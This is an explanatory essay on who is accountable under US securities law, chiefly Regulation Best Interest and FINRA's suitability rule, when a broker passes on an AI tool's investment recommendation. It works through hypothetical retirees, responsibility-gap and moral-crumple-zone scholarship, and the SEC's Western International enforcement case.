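# Who is accountable when a person presents an AI system's decisions: lessons from investment advice law

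## What accountability means when a person presents an AI system's decision

When a person delivers an AI system's decision, the client usually meets only that person. The *fronting person* is the human who deals with the client and presents the system's output as advice or as a decision. How far the fronting person and the companies behind the output should each answer for it is an old question in investment advice, where brokers have long passed on other people's products and analysis.

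Suppose a retired teacher with $200,000 in savings meets with a broker. He types her age, income and goals into a program and reads out the portfolio it returns, which puts half the money into a leveraged exchange-traded fund. Such a fund uses borrowing or derivatives to multiply an index's daily gains and losses. She agrees to the portfolio. Nobody reviews the account for eight months, and by then she has lost $60,000.

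At least six parties played a part in that loss. The broker is the fronting person, legally called a registered representative, which means the licensed individual who deals with customers. He works for a broker-dealer, a firm registered to trade securities for customers or for itself, and a supervisor there let him use the program. A software vendor sold the program to the firm, and a separate developer trained the AI model inside it. The teacher herself also agreed, perhaps after overstating her appetite for risk.

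### Four burdens

When a person presents an AI system's decision, accountability consists of owing a duty, having to explain, taking the punishment and paying for the harm. These four burdens may fall on different parties.

Duty is the easiest part of accountability to assign. Regulation Best Interest, a rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, has been in force since June 2020. It binds both the brokerage firm and the individual broker when they make a recommendation to a retail customer, according to *SEC Regulation Best Interest (Reg BI)*, a guide from FINRA, the industry body that writes and enforces rules for broker-dealers under the SEC's oversight. So the broker and his firm both owe the teacher a duty. The vendor has a contract with the firm but has never met her, and the developer may not know that the firm exists.

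Explaining the decision is harder. The teacher will ask the broker, because he is the one she knows, but he may be able to tell her only what was on his screen. The vendor's engineers could probably tell her which of her answers the program uses. The developer could describe how it trained the model but might still be unable to give a reason for this particular portfolio.

A regulator can punish only those it has authority over. FINRA can discipline its member firms and the people who work for them, but not a vendor that is neither. Its public list of cases involving Regulation Best Interest or the accompanying disclosure form has well over a hundred entries from May 2022 to July 2026, some against firms and some against individuals. The entries for 22 April 2025 are one case against a firm and one against an individual, with consecutive case numbers.

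Compensation is also separate from punishment. A fine does not itself repay the teacher, who is still $60,000 short unless a regulator also orders repayment or she wins a claim. The broker might lose his licence and have no money to pay her. The firm might pay her in full without admitting fault. Unlike the other burdens, the financial loss always falls on somebody. Even if no one owes a duty, can explain the decision or can be punished, the client bears the loss unless another party covers it.

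### Nobody answers, or the wrong person does

Accountability can fail because no one is left to hold responsible. Andreas Matthias (2004) based this argument on control in *The responsibility gap*. He wrote that it is just to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts, could decide freely and had alternatives to choose from. With ordinary machines, the operating manual divides control between maker and user. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because no one expects candles to explode.

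Machines that keep learning after they leave the factory don't fit this division. Matthias imagined an office lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in its building and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted what the lift would learn, and nobody in the building told it to wait, so neither had enough control to deserve the blame. Matthias called such cases the *responsibility gap*. In the teacher's case, the vendor can say that its method was sound, the broker can say that he did not pick the funds, and both claims may be true.

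Matthias rejected the obvious solution of having a human expert check each output and take responsibility for it. He discussed it in a footnote about a program that finds lung cancer in microscope images, which was meant for places that had no pathologist. He reasoned that nobody would need such machines if each one could have an expert beside it.

That reply is much weaker for brokers than for biopsies. A brokerage firm may keep its brokers whether or not they check the software, because clients like to talk to someone and someone has to make the sale. Part of the objection still holds, though. A real check takes time, and saving time is a large part of why a firm would buy the program, so the broker may well be present without checking anything.

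Accountability also depends on which part of the process the person needs to control. The teacher's broker had complete control over whether to read out the model's portfolio, even though he had no control over how the model arrived at it. Matthias conceded that manufacturers might similarly be responsible for selling learning lifts without a proper warning, but set this aside as "a different point". Investment law rests largely on that point, because it requires professionals to take reasonable care before giving advice. A broker or adviser can therefore be negligent in using a system even if he could never have predicted its output. The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) cites court decisions under which simple negligence, with no intent to deceive, is enough for some violations.

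Even where the gap is real, the victim need not bear the cost, because it is common to pay for losses without blaming anyone. Matthias gave the example of a technician on Earth who steers a Mars vehicle into a hole through no fault of her own. He observed that society blames no one and shares the cost, usually through taxes and insurance.

The opposite failure is that the wrong person is held accountable. Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for an automated system that he or she barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the impact to protect the driver, but here the nearest operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

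Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the reactor core, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they shut off the backup pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident. Less than two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline attributing it mainly to human error.

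Her second example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mishandled a stall they could have recovered from. Airbus had begun to replace that type of sensor, but not yet on this aircraft. American news reports focused on the pilots. Elish also discusses a US aviation rule, unchanged for decades, that makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, even though software now does most of the flying. Of the examples in her paper, this rule is the closest to the broker's position, because it holds one person responsible no matter how much of the work a machine does.

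Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents while its display showed the technician that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish points out that when the story broke, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish also notes that the technician could detect the malfunction only from patients' reports of pain.

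The teacher's broker had more information than that technician, because his screen showed the leveraged fund taking up half the portfolio. He also had far more time than the pilots, who had under five minutes, and he was free to say no. Blaming him seems fair. If the portfolio had instead held forty unremarkable funds whose combined risk only the vendor could calculate, he would seem more like the operators at Three Mile Island, who had plenty of readings but lacked the one they needed.

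Elish chose accidents that illustrate a pattern, so they cannot show how common it is, and she wrote about American perceptions of blame, not legal liability. Experiments would be needed to show whether people generally assign blame this way. But her cases do show a danger in the usual remedy for the responsibility gap, in which a regulator requires a named person behind every output. If that person can neither understand the output nor refuse to pass it on, they become a crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they could not prevent.

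### Brokers and advisers under US law

The teacher could have gone instead to an *investment adviser*, a firm or person that gives investment advice for pay. Under the Advisers Act of 1940, an investment adviser owes its clients a fiduciary duty, which consists of a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care requires advice in the client's best interest, based on a reasonable understanding of her objectives and a reasonable investigation of the investment. The duty of loyalty requires the adviser to eliminate its conflicts of interest or disclose them fully.

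The fiduciary duty covers the entire relationship. The SEC wrote in 2019 that an adviser and client can agree on the duty's scope but cannot waive it, however sophisticated the client. The agency added that an adviser may rarely, if ever, ask a retail client to release the adviser from liability that the law does not let the client waive. A clause disclaiming liability for the software's recommendations would presumably meet the same objection.

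The firm also owes the client the same duty when no person presents its advice. A *robo-adviser* is an investment adviser that chooses and manages portfolios mainly through software, and the SEC's interpretation applies to it in full.

A broker's duty arises each time he makes a *recommendation*, meaning a communication that a customer would reasonably take as a suggestion to act. An adviser's duty continues between recommendations, and in the teacher's case that could decide the outcome. Leveraged funds are mainly short-term trading tools, and the SEC warned that they may not suit a retail client who has no specific short-term aim. If one does suit her at the start, the adviser would have to monitor it daily. An adviser who charged the teacher a yearly percentage of her savings and then ignored the account for eight months would be accountable for that neglect as well as for the initial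 advice. The SEC quotes the legal scholar Arthur Laby, who wrote that "no duty to monitor is required" of a broker whose customer makes her own trading decisions.

The contrast is not absolute. An adviser who sells a single financial plan for a single fee is unlikely to have a duty to monitor either. SEC staff have also played down the difference, writing in the April 2023 *Staff Bulletin* on care obligations that the broker and adviser standards generally produce "substantially similar results" for retail investors, despite their different triggers. That is easier to accept for the day of the sale than for the months after it, when most problems with software that keeps adjusting a portfolio would arise.

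### Why investment advice is a useful test

Brokers rarely make what they sell. Other companies assemble the funds and issue the bonds, and analysts in another department often write the research. Regulators therefore had to decide, long before language models, how much a person must know about something someone else made before presenting it to a client. In 2023, SEC staff said that a professional cannot rely solely on the firm's review of the investments on its approved list, and must personally understand an investment before recommending it. The same question of whether a professional can rely solely on the firm's review arises when the firm has approved an AI system.

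An old rule that brokers must understand the product is harder to apply to an AI model than to a bond. A diligent broker can read a bond's terms, but a model gives each client a different answer, and there may be no document that explains why. The rule could mean understanding the portfolio the system produces or understanding the system itself, which is far more demanding.

By early 2026, regulators had not settled who is accountable when a person presents an AI system's decision. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke wrote in *AI heightens old compliance risks for investment advisers* that AI had not "as yet" changed advisers' obligations under the Advisers Act. But Brian Daly, who directs the SEC's Division of Investment Management, left open in a February speech who would be responsible for information that an AI tool generates, according to Vigilant's *SEC Director of IM Discusses AI in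 Investment Management* (2026). Orrick's *SEC official envisions AI modernizing adviser-investor communications* (2026) reports that Daly also said worries about liability were slowing the industry's adoption of AI. By July, 85% of firms in an industry survey called AI their top compliance concern, up 28 points from 2025, according to Almazora's *AI compliance testing surges as SEC steps up scrutiny of advisers* (2026).

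AI developers are the furthest from the client and have had the least attention. The broker and adviser standards bind firms that deal with investors and the people who work for those firms, so they don't bind a developer that only supplies a model. Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee listed "the accountability of AI developers" among their concerns in a letter to SEC chairman Paul Atkins about AI agents on retail trading platforms, according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*.

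## A broker who passes on an AI recommendation

Two US rules govern what a broker may recommend. FINRA's Rule 2111 sets out the duty of *suitability*, which requires a broker to have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation fits the customer. Regulation Best Interest has replaced Rule 2111 for retail customers, but Rule 2111 still applies to all others. Neither rule mentions AI, so a broker who relays an AI system's advice has to apply the rules' general wording.

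Suppose a 68-year-old client has $400,000 at a brokerage firm, all in index funds that she can sell on any trading day. She withdraws some each year to live on. Her broker enters her details into an AI tool, which the firm licenses from a software vendor. The tool recommends moving $160,000 into a private credit fund, which lends to companies and limits how quickly investors can withdraw. The fund has a 5% sales charge. The broker recommends the move, and she agrees.

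The sales charge costs her $8,000 at once. Only $152,000 reaches the fund, which must gain about 5.3% to bring her back to $160,000. If the fund charges 1.5 percentage points a year more than her index funds did, she pays about $2,280 extra in the first year. If the fund's value stayed flat for five years, the extra fees would reach $11,400 and bring her total cost to $19,400, about 12% of the money she moved.

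She may also have trouble redeeming her shares. In the second quarter of 2026, investors in Blackstone Private Credit Fund asked to redeem roughly 10% of its shares, about twice the 5% that such funds typically allow (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). If her fund faced the same demand, capped redemptions at 5% and filled requests in proportion, she would get about half of what she asked for that quarter.

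### The suitability rule and the customers it still covers

FINRA's *2111. Suitability* sets out three tests. *Reasonable-basis suitability* requires the broker to research a product enough to understand its potential risks and rewards, and to have grounds to believe that it suits at least some investors. *Customer-specific suitability* compares the product with one customer's profile, which includes age, finances, other investments, time horizon, need for ready cash and tolerance for risk. *Quantitative suitability* concerns the number of trades, which can be excessive even when each trade is sensible on its own.

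A broker who recommends a good product can still fail the reasonable-basis test, because recommending a product without understanding it is itself a violation of the rule. It is no defence that the AI tool happened to be right or that the firm approved the product. FINRA does say in its FAQ on the rule that a broker may generally rely on the firm's fair and balanced explanation of the risks and rewards, but he must look further if he is still unsure or suspects that something is missing. This allowance covers only explanations, so it doesn't apply when a tool returns just a fund's name and a score of 92 out of 100.

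The customer-specific test restricts what software may fill in. According to the FAQ, a broker can usually trust the customer's answers unless there are warning signs, such as diminished capacity, but cannot make assumptions about anything the customer declines to disclose. An AI tool could easily estimate a missing risk tolerance from the customer's age and past trades. The FAQ cites a 2003 SEC decision that contrasts concrete information from the customer with guesswork. A prediction based on how similar people behave looks closer to guesswork, though the firm might argue that it is evidence and not an assumption.

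Rule 2111 excludes any recommendation that Regulation Best Interest covers. It still applies to organisations, such as pension funds, companies and charities, and to individuals who want the advice mainly for business purposes. If the $400,000 belonged to a small charity, the broker would have to meet all three tests.

An institutional exemption can release the broker from the customer-specific test. The customer must be a bank, an insurer, a registered adviser or fund, or anyone else with total assets of at least $50 million. The broker must reasonably believe that the customer can evaluate investment risks independently, and the customer must affirmatively indicate that it is exercising its own judgment. The customer can do this by phone, but not by staying silent. The indication may cover a single trade, a class of assets or everything the broker recommends. If the customer has delegated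 its decisions to an agent, such as an investment adviser, the broker applies these conditions to the agent.

The exemption does not cover the other two tests, so a broker who sells the credit fund to a $60 million pension plan must still understand the fund. In FINRA's view, the broker's full duty also returns if a generally capable institution cannot evaluate a particular type of instrument. The pension plan's staff could probably assess the credit fund's loans without knowing why the AI tool chose the fund. It is harder to see how they could exercise independent judgment over a strategy of making whatever trades the tool suggests.

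The $50 million category formally includes wealthy individuals, but it has little effect for them under Regulation Best Interest, which defines a retail customer as any natural person who uses a recommendation primarily for personal, family or household purposes. The definition has no upper limit on wealth, so a billionaire investing for her family is a retail customer. The rule also has no exemption for people who declare that they can look after themselves.

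The 68-year-old therefore cannot release the broker by ticking a box that says she used her own judgment. Rule 2111 expressly forbids brokers to disclaim their responsibilities under it. Regulation Best Interest has no such sentence, but it is a rule under the Securities Exchange Act, which voids agreements to waive compliance with its rules.

### What Regulation Best Interest requires, and of whom

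At FINRA's annual conference in 2023, Nicole McCafferty, a senior director at the regulator, warned firms not to assume that Regulation Best Interest doesn't apply when a computer generates the recommendation, as some had done. FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its guidance for 2026, says that its rules and the securities laws "continue to apply" when firms use generative AI, just as they do with any other tool. A quarter of FINRA's members have reported using generative AI tools, twice the share of a year earlier, Almazora writes.

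The rule's wording supports FINRA, because it has no exception based on how a firm or broker arrived at a recommendation. The broker clearly made a recommendation, because he urged a named fund on the client.

*Regulation best interest*, in the eCFR, the US government's online code of federal regulations, sets a general duty and four component obligations. Under the general duty, the firm and the broker must act in the customer's best interest at the time of the recommendation, without placing either one's interest ahead of hers. They satisfy this duty by meeting all the component obligations that apply to them.

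| Obligation | What it requires | Firm | Broker | AI vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Written disclosure of role, costs, limits on the service and conflicts, no later than the recommendation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Care | Reasonable diligence, care and skill in making the recommendation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Conflict of interest | Written policies to identify conflicts and to disclose, reduce or eliminate them | Yes | No | No |
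| Compliance | Written policies reasonably designed to achieve compliance with the whole rule | Yes | No | No |

The division depends on whom each provision names. Disclosure and care apply to the "broker, dealer, or natural person who is an associated person", which includes the individual broker. The other two obligations apply only to "the broker or dealer", which in the statute means the firm. SIFMA's *Regulation Best Interest*, a summary by the securities industry's trade association, divides them the same way. This makes practical sense because a broker seldom sets his own pay or chooses the firm's software.

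SIFMA also points out that the SEC chose wording that favours the industry. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 had suggested requiring brokers to advise "without regard to" their own financial interest, but the SEC only requires them not to put that interest ahead of the customer's. The firm and the broker may therefore earn money from the $8,000 sales charge, as long as this isn't why they recommended the fund.

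### The duty of care

Regulation Best Interest's care obligation follows the three suitability tests, but it requires the broker to understand a product's costs as well as the potential risks and rewards covered by Rule 2111. SEC staff say he must always consider cost but need not choose the cheapest option. The broker in this case must know about the $8,000 and the higher yearly fee, and have a reason to think the fund is worth them.

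The broker must also know who borrows from the fund, how it values loans that nobody trades, and when investors can withdraw. An AI summary may not be enough. The failings listed in FINRA's *Reg BI and Form CRS* include some firms' sole reliance on information from an investment's issuer. FINRA also reports that member firms use generative AI most often to summarise documents and extract information from them. If the tool summarises the credit fund's own brochure, a broker who reads only the summary is still relying solely on the issuer, and the model may also have invented a withdrawal right.

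It is less clear whether the broker must also understand the AI tool. The rule requires him to understand the potential risks, rewards and costs "associated with the recommendation". For a single purchase, this most naturally means that he must understand the fund and its effect on the client's savings. He could do so without knowing how the model ranks funds, just as he can recommend a share that a colleague suggested without knowing how the colleague thinks.

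This reading no longer holds if he recommends that she let the tool run the account. The rule also covers recommendations of an investment strategy, and here the strategy would be whatever the model decides. Its risks would include the model's behaviour, such as how it reacts to a falling market, so a broker who knew only today's portfolio would not understand what he was recommending.

In *Keeping up with the regulators* (2024), Nicolas and Nathanson, two securities lawyers at WilmerHale, found no specific regulatory guidance on AI under Regulation Best Interest. They advise extra controls for "black box" models, including human review of the output and human decisions about it. They also cite FINRA's suggestion that firms build explainability into their checks on a model, for example by requiring a written summary of the main inputs and the reasons for a result. Such a summary would help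 the broker answer the client's questions only if it described what the model actually did, since a language model can write a plausible reason for recommending almost any fund.

The recommendation also has to suit this client. It would tie up 40% of her savings, and she lives partly on withdrawals. FINRA has criticised recommendations that put a sizable part of a customer's liquid wealth into complex or risky products when this conflicted with the customer's risk tolerance or objectives. SEC staff suggest that brokers consider excluding investments with little or no secondary market for clients who badly need ready cash. On the facts so far, the recommendation looks hard to defend.

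More facts could change that. Suppose she withdraws $24,000 a year. The remaining $240,000 would last ten years even if it earned nothing, and she might also have a generous pension and want more income. Regulation Best Interest does not ban complex or risky products, although SEC staff expect "heightened scrutiny" of them. The broker might then be able to justify recommending some of the fund, perhaps $40,000 of it, with a charge of $2,000. To do so, he would need to know these facts about her and to have thought about the amount.

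A broker's sincere trust in the tool would not be enough, because SEC staff describe the test as objective. An instruction from his employer would not help him much either. The FAQ on Rule 2111 recounts cases in which FINRA and the SEC found violations by brokers who gave in to pressure. One recommended new share issues that his firm was pushing, so that he could keep his job, and another sold speculative, high-commission securities because he felt pressured by his firm. A broker whose manager expects him to follow the AI tool is in much the same position. He owes the duty personally, even if he would lose his job for fulfilling it.

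### Comparing the alternatives

The phrase "reasonably available alternatives" comes from the SEC's 2019 explanation of Regulation Best Interest, not from the rule's text. The SEC called considering such alternatives an inherent part of a best-interest recommendation and a key improvement on the old suitability standard. The 2023 staff bulletin supplies most of the detail. It has no legal force of its own, but it shows what examiners are likely to look for.

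Under the staff's approach, the broker should start with a broad range of investments that could meet the client's aims and then narrow it to fit her profile. If this client wants more income, he might compare the credit fund with Treasury bonds, with leaving her money where it is, or with a short-term bond fund that has no sales charge and allows withdrawals on any trading day. Choosing the bond fund would save her $8,000 immediately. Comparing two share classes of the same fund would probably not satisfy the staff. He does not have to examine every product the firm offers, but he cannot avoid a comparison by saying that the fund is unique, since a different product may serve the same purpose.

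SEC staff want a broker to compare alternatives early in the process, before he decides what to recommend. But when an AI tool gives him a single fund, the software has already narrowed the options. If he then looks up two alternatives to put in the file, he is making the comparison late, as the staff warned against.

Software can do the comparing, however. FINRA describes systems that automatically compare a recommended product with alternatives as an effective practice. It also suggests that firms make sure any technology that generates recommendations takes into account the costs of both the firm's own products and other companies' products. A tool that showed the broker the ten funds it rejected, with their costs and the reasons for rejecting them, would put him in a much better position than one that showed only the fund it recommended. He might even compare more funds than he could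 have alone.

The tool must also be able to find that no product suits the customer. SEC staff say that even the most appropriate product on a limited list may not be in a customer's best interest, in which case the broker should not recommend anything from the list. A program that always returns its highest-ranked fund cannot reject every option, so the broker has to judge whether that fund is in the customer's best interest.

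Regulators have acted against firms that failed to compare investments with alternatives, though the SEC's examples include investment advisers, whose duty of care is separate from the broker's. In 2021 the SEC settled a case against Rothschild Investment Corp., an adviser that had recommended money market funds that paid it a share of their revenue. The SEC found that the firm had failed to consider similar funds with lower costs and higher yields. The case didn't involve AI, but a recommendation tool could easily produce the same result if its list contained only funds that shared revenue with the firm.

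### Why disclosure is not enough

Before or at the time of the recommendation, the firm and the broker must tell the client in writing about the 5% charge and the yearly fees. They must also explain that he is acting as a broker, describe any important limits on what he can recommend, and disclose conflicts of interest connected with the advice. The use of AI is not on the list. They might still have to disclose it if it were a material fact about the service, for instance if the tool considered only 30 funds, but the text is not clear on this.

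Suppose the paperwork fully discloses the $8,000 charge, the withdrawal limits, the firm's share of the revenue and the role of the AI tool, and the client signs every page. This meets the disclosure obligation, but the broker must also meet the care obligation. If he had no reasonable basis for putting 40% of her savings into the fund, he has still broken the rule. FINRA says that disclosure alone cannot satisfy the standard. The client pays a broker partly because she can't judge such a fund herself, and a description of its risks does not give her that ability.

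In this respect Regulation Best Interest can be stricter than an adviser's fiduciary duty. Nicolas and Nathanson point out that advisers can often deal with a conflict by disclosing it fully and getting the client's informed consent. A brokerage firm must eliminate some conflicts even if it discloses them. For example, it could not offer its brokers a bonus for selling the credit fund during March.

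For other conflicts, the firm's duty depends on whose incentive is involved. It must reduce, or "mitigate", any conflict that gives an individual broker an incentive to put his own or the firm's interest first. He clearly has such an incentive if he earns $4,000 from selling the credit fund and nothing from leaving her in index funds. FINRA suggests reducing the differences between the percentages that brokers earn on products of the same type, but this would help only if he were choosing between credit funds.

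Suppose instead that the broker earns the same whatever he sells, but the fund's manager pays the firm, and the AI tool ranks funds higher if their managers pay. No individual has an incentive to favor those funds, so the specific duty to mitigate doesn't apply. The firm must still identify the conflict and at least disclose it, and the care obligation still forbids the firm to put its own interest ahead of the client's. But the wording of the mitigation duty assumes that conflicts affect clients through salespeople's pay, and an AI tool can steer a client even when no salesperson earns more from the sale.

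Another provision partly closes this gap. If the tool considers only funds that pay the firm, that is a limitation on what it can recommend. The firm must disclose the limitation and prevent it from leading to recommendations that favour the firm over the customer.

Payments to the vendor are harder to classify under the rule. A fund manager might pay the software company for a higher ranking without the brokerage firm's knowledge. The rule defines a conflict as an interest that might incline a firm or broker, "consciously or unconsciously", to make a recommendation that is not disinterested. That wording more naturally describes the broker's own interests, though one could argue that a hidden payment inclines him unconsciously because he follows a ranking that someone bought. Nicolas and Nathanson advise firms to look for conflicts in a model and its data, which is probably the best protection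 available to the client.

The compliance obligation requires the firm to turn all this into instructions that people can follow. FINRA has criticised firms whose written procedures repeated the rule without explaining how to comply. For example, some procedures required brokers to consider costs and alternatives but didn't explain how. A policy that only required brokers to review AI recommendations would have the same defect. A useful policy would specify which facts the broker should check, what to compare and when to reject the tool's advice.

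The rule does not require a written reason for every recommendation, but SEC staff warn that a firm may struggle to prove compliance without one. FINRA's list of warning signs includes a broker who records the same reason for different types of customers. Generative AI weakens that check because it can write a different, well-phrased reason for each client in seconds. FINRA's older guidance on Rule 2111 says that documentation does not cure an unsuitable recommendation, and this applies equally to documents that a model wrote.

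### Too many trades

The $160,000 purchase is a single transaction, so it raises no question of excessive trading. But an AI tool that monitors the market all day could suggest a great many trades. Two ratios help show when trading is excessive.

Suppose the client keeps the credit fund, and the tool makes recommendations for her other $240,000. Each month the broker follows its advice to sell $120,000 of her holdings and buy $120,000 of something else. *Turnover* is a year's purchases divided by the account's average equity, the value of what she owns there. Her purchases total $1.44 million over the year, so if the average equity stays at $240,000, turnover is 6.

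The *cost-to-equity ratio* is a year's trading costs divided by the same average equity. If she pays 1% on every sale and purchase, the costs are $2,400 a month, or $28,800 a year, and the ratio is 12%. Her investments must gain 12% that year before she makes any money. At 2%, the costs double to $57,600 and the ratio to 24%.

The usual warning levels are a turnover of 6 and a cost-to-equity ratio of 20%. They come from past SEC and FINRA decisions about excessive trading, which FINRA says the quantitative test codifies. Rule 2111 mentions both ratios but sets no thresholds. At 1% a trade, the client's account reaches the warning level for turnover but not for cost, and at 2% it reaches both. Lower figures might still be excessive for a retired person with modest aims, since the test depends on her profile.

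The client's approval of every trade does not help the broker. FINRA's older guidance applied the quantitative test only to a broker who controlled the account, formally or in practice, but neither the current Rule 2111 nor Regulation Best Interest has that condition. This matters for AI tools because a client who accepts a stream of confidently worded suggestions may approve dozens of trades without anyone else controlling her account.

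The cost ratio may become less useful, however. Brokers once had an obvious motive to trade too much because they earned a commission on each trade, and the ratio measures the resulting costs. Software that trades without commission could reach a turnover of 30 with very low visible costs, while the client still loses money to taxes and the gap between buying and selling prices.

### What the rule leaves out

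The AI vendor owes the client no duty under Regulation Best Interest, even if the tool's advice was poor and the broker only read it aloud. A vendor that began recommending securities directly to the public might have to register as a broker or an adviser, but one that only licenses software to firms can usually avoid registering.

The law reaches the vendor indirectly, through the firm. Nicolas and Nathanson note that a firm that outsources a function must still ensure that the other company performs it in line with securities law. The brokerage firm can use its contract to demand test results, information about how the tool ranks funds, and repayment if a defect causes losses. A large firm may get those terms, but a small one may have to accept the vendor's standard contract and still owes the client the same duties.

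The rule also covers little of what happens after the sale. Suppose that in November the AI tool warns the broker that the credit fund is restricting withdrawals. If he tells the client to keep the fund, he is making a new recommendation and must have a reasonable basis for it on that day. If he says nothing, he has normally made no recommendation, and the rule doesn't cover his silence unless the firm has agreed to monitor her account. In that case, SIFMA notes, the rule extends to implicit recommendations to hold. Without such an agreement, a broker who gets such a warning is legally safer keeping it to himself. Better software makes this gap more troubling, because he will more often know that something is wrong.

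Finally, the client cannot sue for a violation of Regulation Best Interest itself. The rule's text gives her no right to sue, and the SEC wrote when it adopted the rule that it did not intend to create one. The SEC and FINRA enforce the rule. The SEC planned new reviews of brokers under it in its 2027 examination priorities (Almazora, 2026, *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*). But an examiner checks only a sample of a firm's business and may never see her account.

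To recover her money, she would need another basis, such as negligence, misrepresentation or breach of contract. Brokerage agreements usually require FINRA arbitration for such claims. Her lawyer could cite the rule as evidence of what a careful broker would have done, though the arbitrators would not have to treat a violation as decisive. Recovering from the vendor would be harder because it has no contract with her and probably no agreement to arbitrate, so she would have to go to court. There she would have to show that the vendor owed her a duty of care or that the software was a defective product, and then that the defect, rather than the broker's advice, caused her loss.

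## Brokers who sold bonds they did not understand

The SEC's first case under Regulation Best Interest, *SEC v. Western International Securities*, concerned brokers who recommended a bond without knowing how its issuer made money. In the case, filed in June 2022, the SEC charged the brokers personally with failing to understand a bond their firm allowed them to sell. The case did not involve AI, but a broker who passes on an AI system's choice could face the same charge.

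GWG Holdings, a listed company in Texas, issued the bonds. It used to buy life insurance policies from their owners, pay the premiums and collect the benefits when the insured people died. In 2018 and 2019, a series of deals put the management of another company, Beneficient, in control of GWG. GWG then stopped buying policies and began providing cash to investors who held hard-to-sell assets. It had a history of losses and went bankrupt in April 2022, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2022).

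In June 2020, after the change of business, GWG offered a new series of its "L Bonds". These were unrated, paid fixed interest of 5.5% to 8.5% and required a minimum investment of $25,000, according to another law firm, Seward & Kissel. The prospectus warned that buyers could lose their entire investment, and that the bonds suited only people with substantial financial resources and no need for ready cash.

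Western, a California brokerage firm, sold $13.3 million of L Bonds between July 2020 and April 2021. When the SEC (2022) announced the charges, it alleged that many of the buyers lived on fixed incomes and had moderate risk tolerances, and that the brokers had recommended the bonds to at least seven customers without a reasonable basis.

### What the five brokers had missed

The SEC alleged that some of the brokers thought GWG was still investing in life insurance, or had never heard of its deal with Beneficient. Some did not know whether GWG was profitable. Some thought the insurance policies secured the bonds, when other creditors had first claim on those policies. Several described the bonds as relatively safe.

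Western had contributed to the brokers' ignorance. It required them to take an online course on L Bonds before recommending them, but anyone who had taken the course for an earlier series could skip the new one. Four of the five skipped it, so they knew only about a business that GWG had since left. Western's chief compliance officer had investigated the 2020 bonds but did not share the findings with the brokers, and supervisors approved the purchases. Perkins Coie's *SEC's First Reg BI Lawsuit Takes Strong Position on Individual Liability* (2022), the source of these details, calls the decision to charge the brokers aggressive because they seem to have followed Western's procedures for learning about the bonds.

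The decision was harsh, but it was fair if the allegations were true. GWG had publicly disclosed its new business, and its prospectus described the bonds as high-risk. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, these brokers could have found the missing facts by reading the documents available to them.

Warner (2024), a defence lawyer, writes in *Lessons from the Wind-Up of the SEC’s First Major ‘Care Obligation’* that SEC staff accepted the bonds were a reasonable choice for some retail customers. The SEC's complaint was that the brokers knew too little to tell which customers those were. A broker who relays an AI tool's recommendation has the same problem if he cannot say what kind of client it would harm.

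The SEC charged all six defendants under the care obligation. It also charged Western under the compliance obligation, alleging that the firm had copied much of its written policy from the SEC's own guide for small firms. Western had set no minimum net worth for buyers of the bonds. Ropes & Gray thought a regulator might have brought a similar case under the older suitability rules, so the duty to understand was probably not new.

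### How the case ended

The defendants denied the allegations. They also argued that Regulation Best Interest was too vague to give them fair notice of what it required, according to Carlton Fields' *The SEC's First Reg BI Action and Challenges* (2023). The SEC asked the court to strike these defences, and Warner reports that the court refused. In July 2024 both sides agreed to settle, so no court decided whether the defences were valid. The firm and the brokers neither admitted nor denied the allegations (SEC, 2024).

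| | Western | Each broker |
|---|---|---|
| Charges | Care and compliance obligations | Care obligation |
| Alleged commissions and fees from L Bonds | About $187,000 | About $5,400 to $32,500 |
| Repayment, with interest | $36,468.63 | $5,808 to $31,699 |
| Civil penalty | $160,000 | $12,500 |
| Court order not to violate the rule again | Yes | Yes |

The figures for the brokers' repayments come from Stradley Ronon's *As Regulation Best Interest Enforcement Cases Accelerate, It’s Time to Shift Strategy*. Western repaid much less than $187,000 because it returned only what it had kept from these five brokers' sales after the rule took effect.

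The defendants agreed to pay just over $327,000 in total, according to freewritings.law's *SEC Settles Reg BI Case Against California Broker-Dealer* (2024). That is about 2.5% of the $13.3 million customers had put into the bonds. Even if all of it went to those customers, someone who had invested $25,000 would get back about $615.

Customers were not certain to get any of the money. Under the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Final Judgment as to Defendant Western International Securities, Inc*, the SEC holds the firm's payment and may propose a plan to distribute it. Customers could still sue Western, which may not use its penalty to reduce any damages it owes them. The case punished both the firm and the individuals but left compensation mostly to other proceedings.

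### The older cases behind the duty

The duty to understand a recommendation is much older than Regulation Best Interest. In 1962 and 1963, five securities salesmen in New York recommended shares in U.S. Sonics, an electronics company that had never made a profit and was insolvent. One salesman, Arthur Gladstone, had received a 14-page report predicting a bright future for the company. The report named no author and contained no financial statements. He told customers that Value Line, an investment research company, had written it, and that Sonics would make Xerox "look like a standstill".

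The SEC barred all five salesmen from working for any broker-dealer, one of them for only 60 days, and they appealed. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the bans in *Hanly v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1969). It reasoned that a securities dealer's position implies that he has an adequate basis for his opinions. When he recommends a security, he also implies that he has investigated it reasonably and that his advice rests on that investigation. He may not rely blindly on the issuer or on recommendations in sales literature, and he must investigate small, new companies more thoroughly. The customer's sophistication is not a defence.

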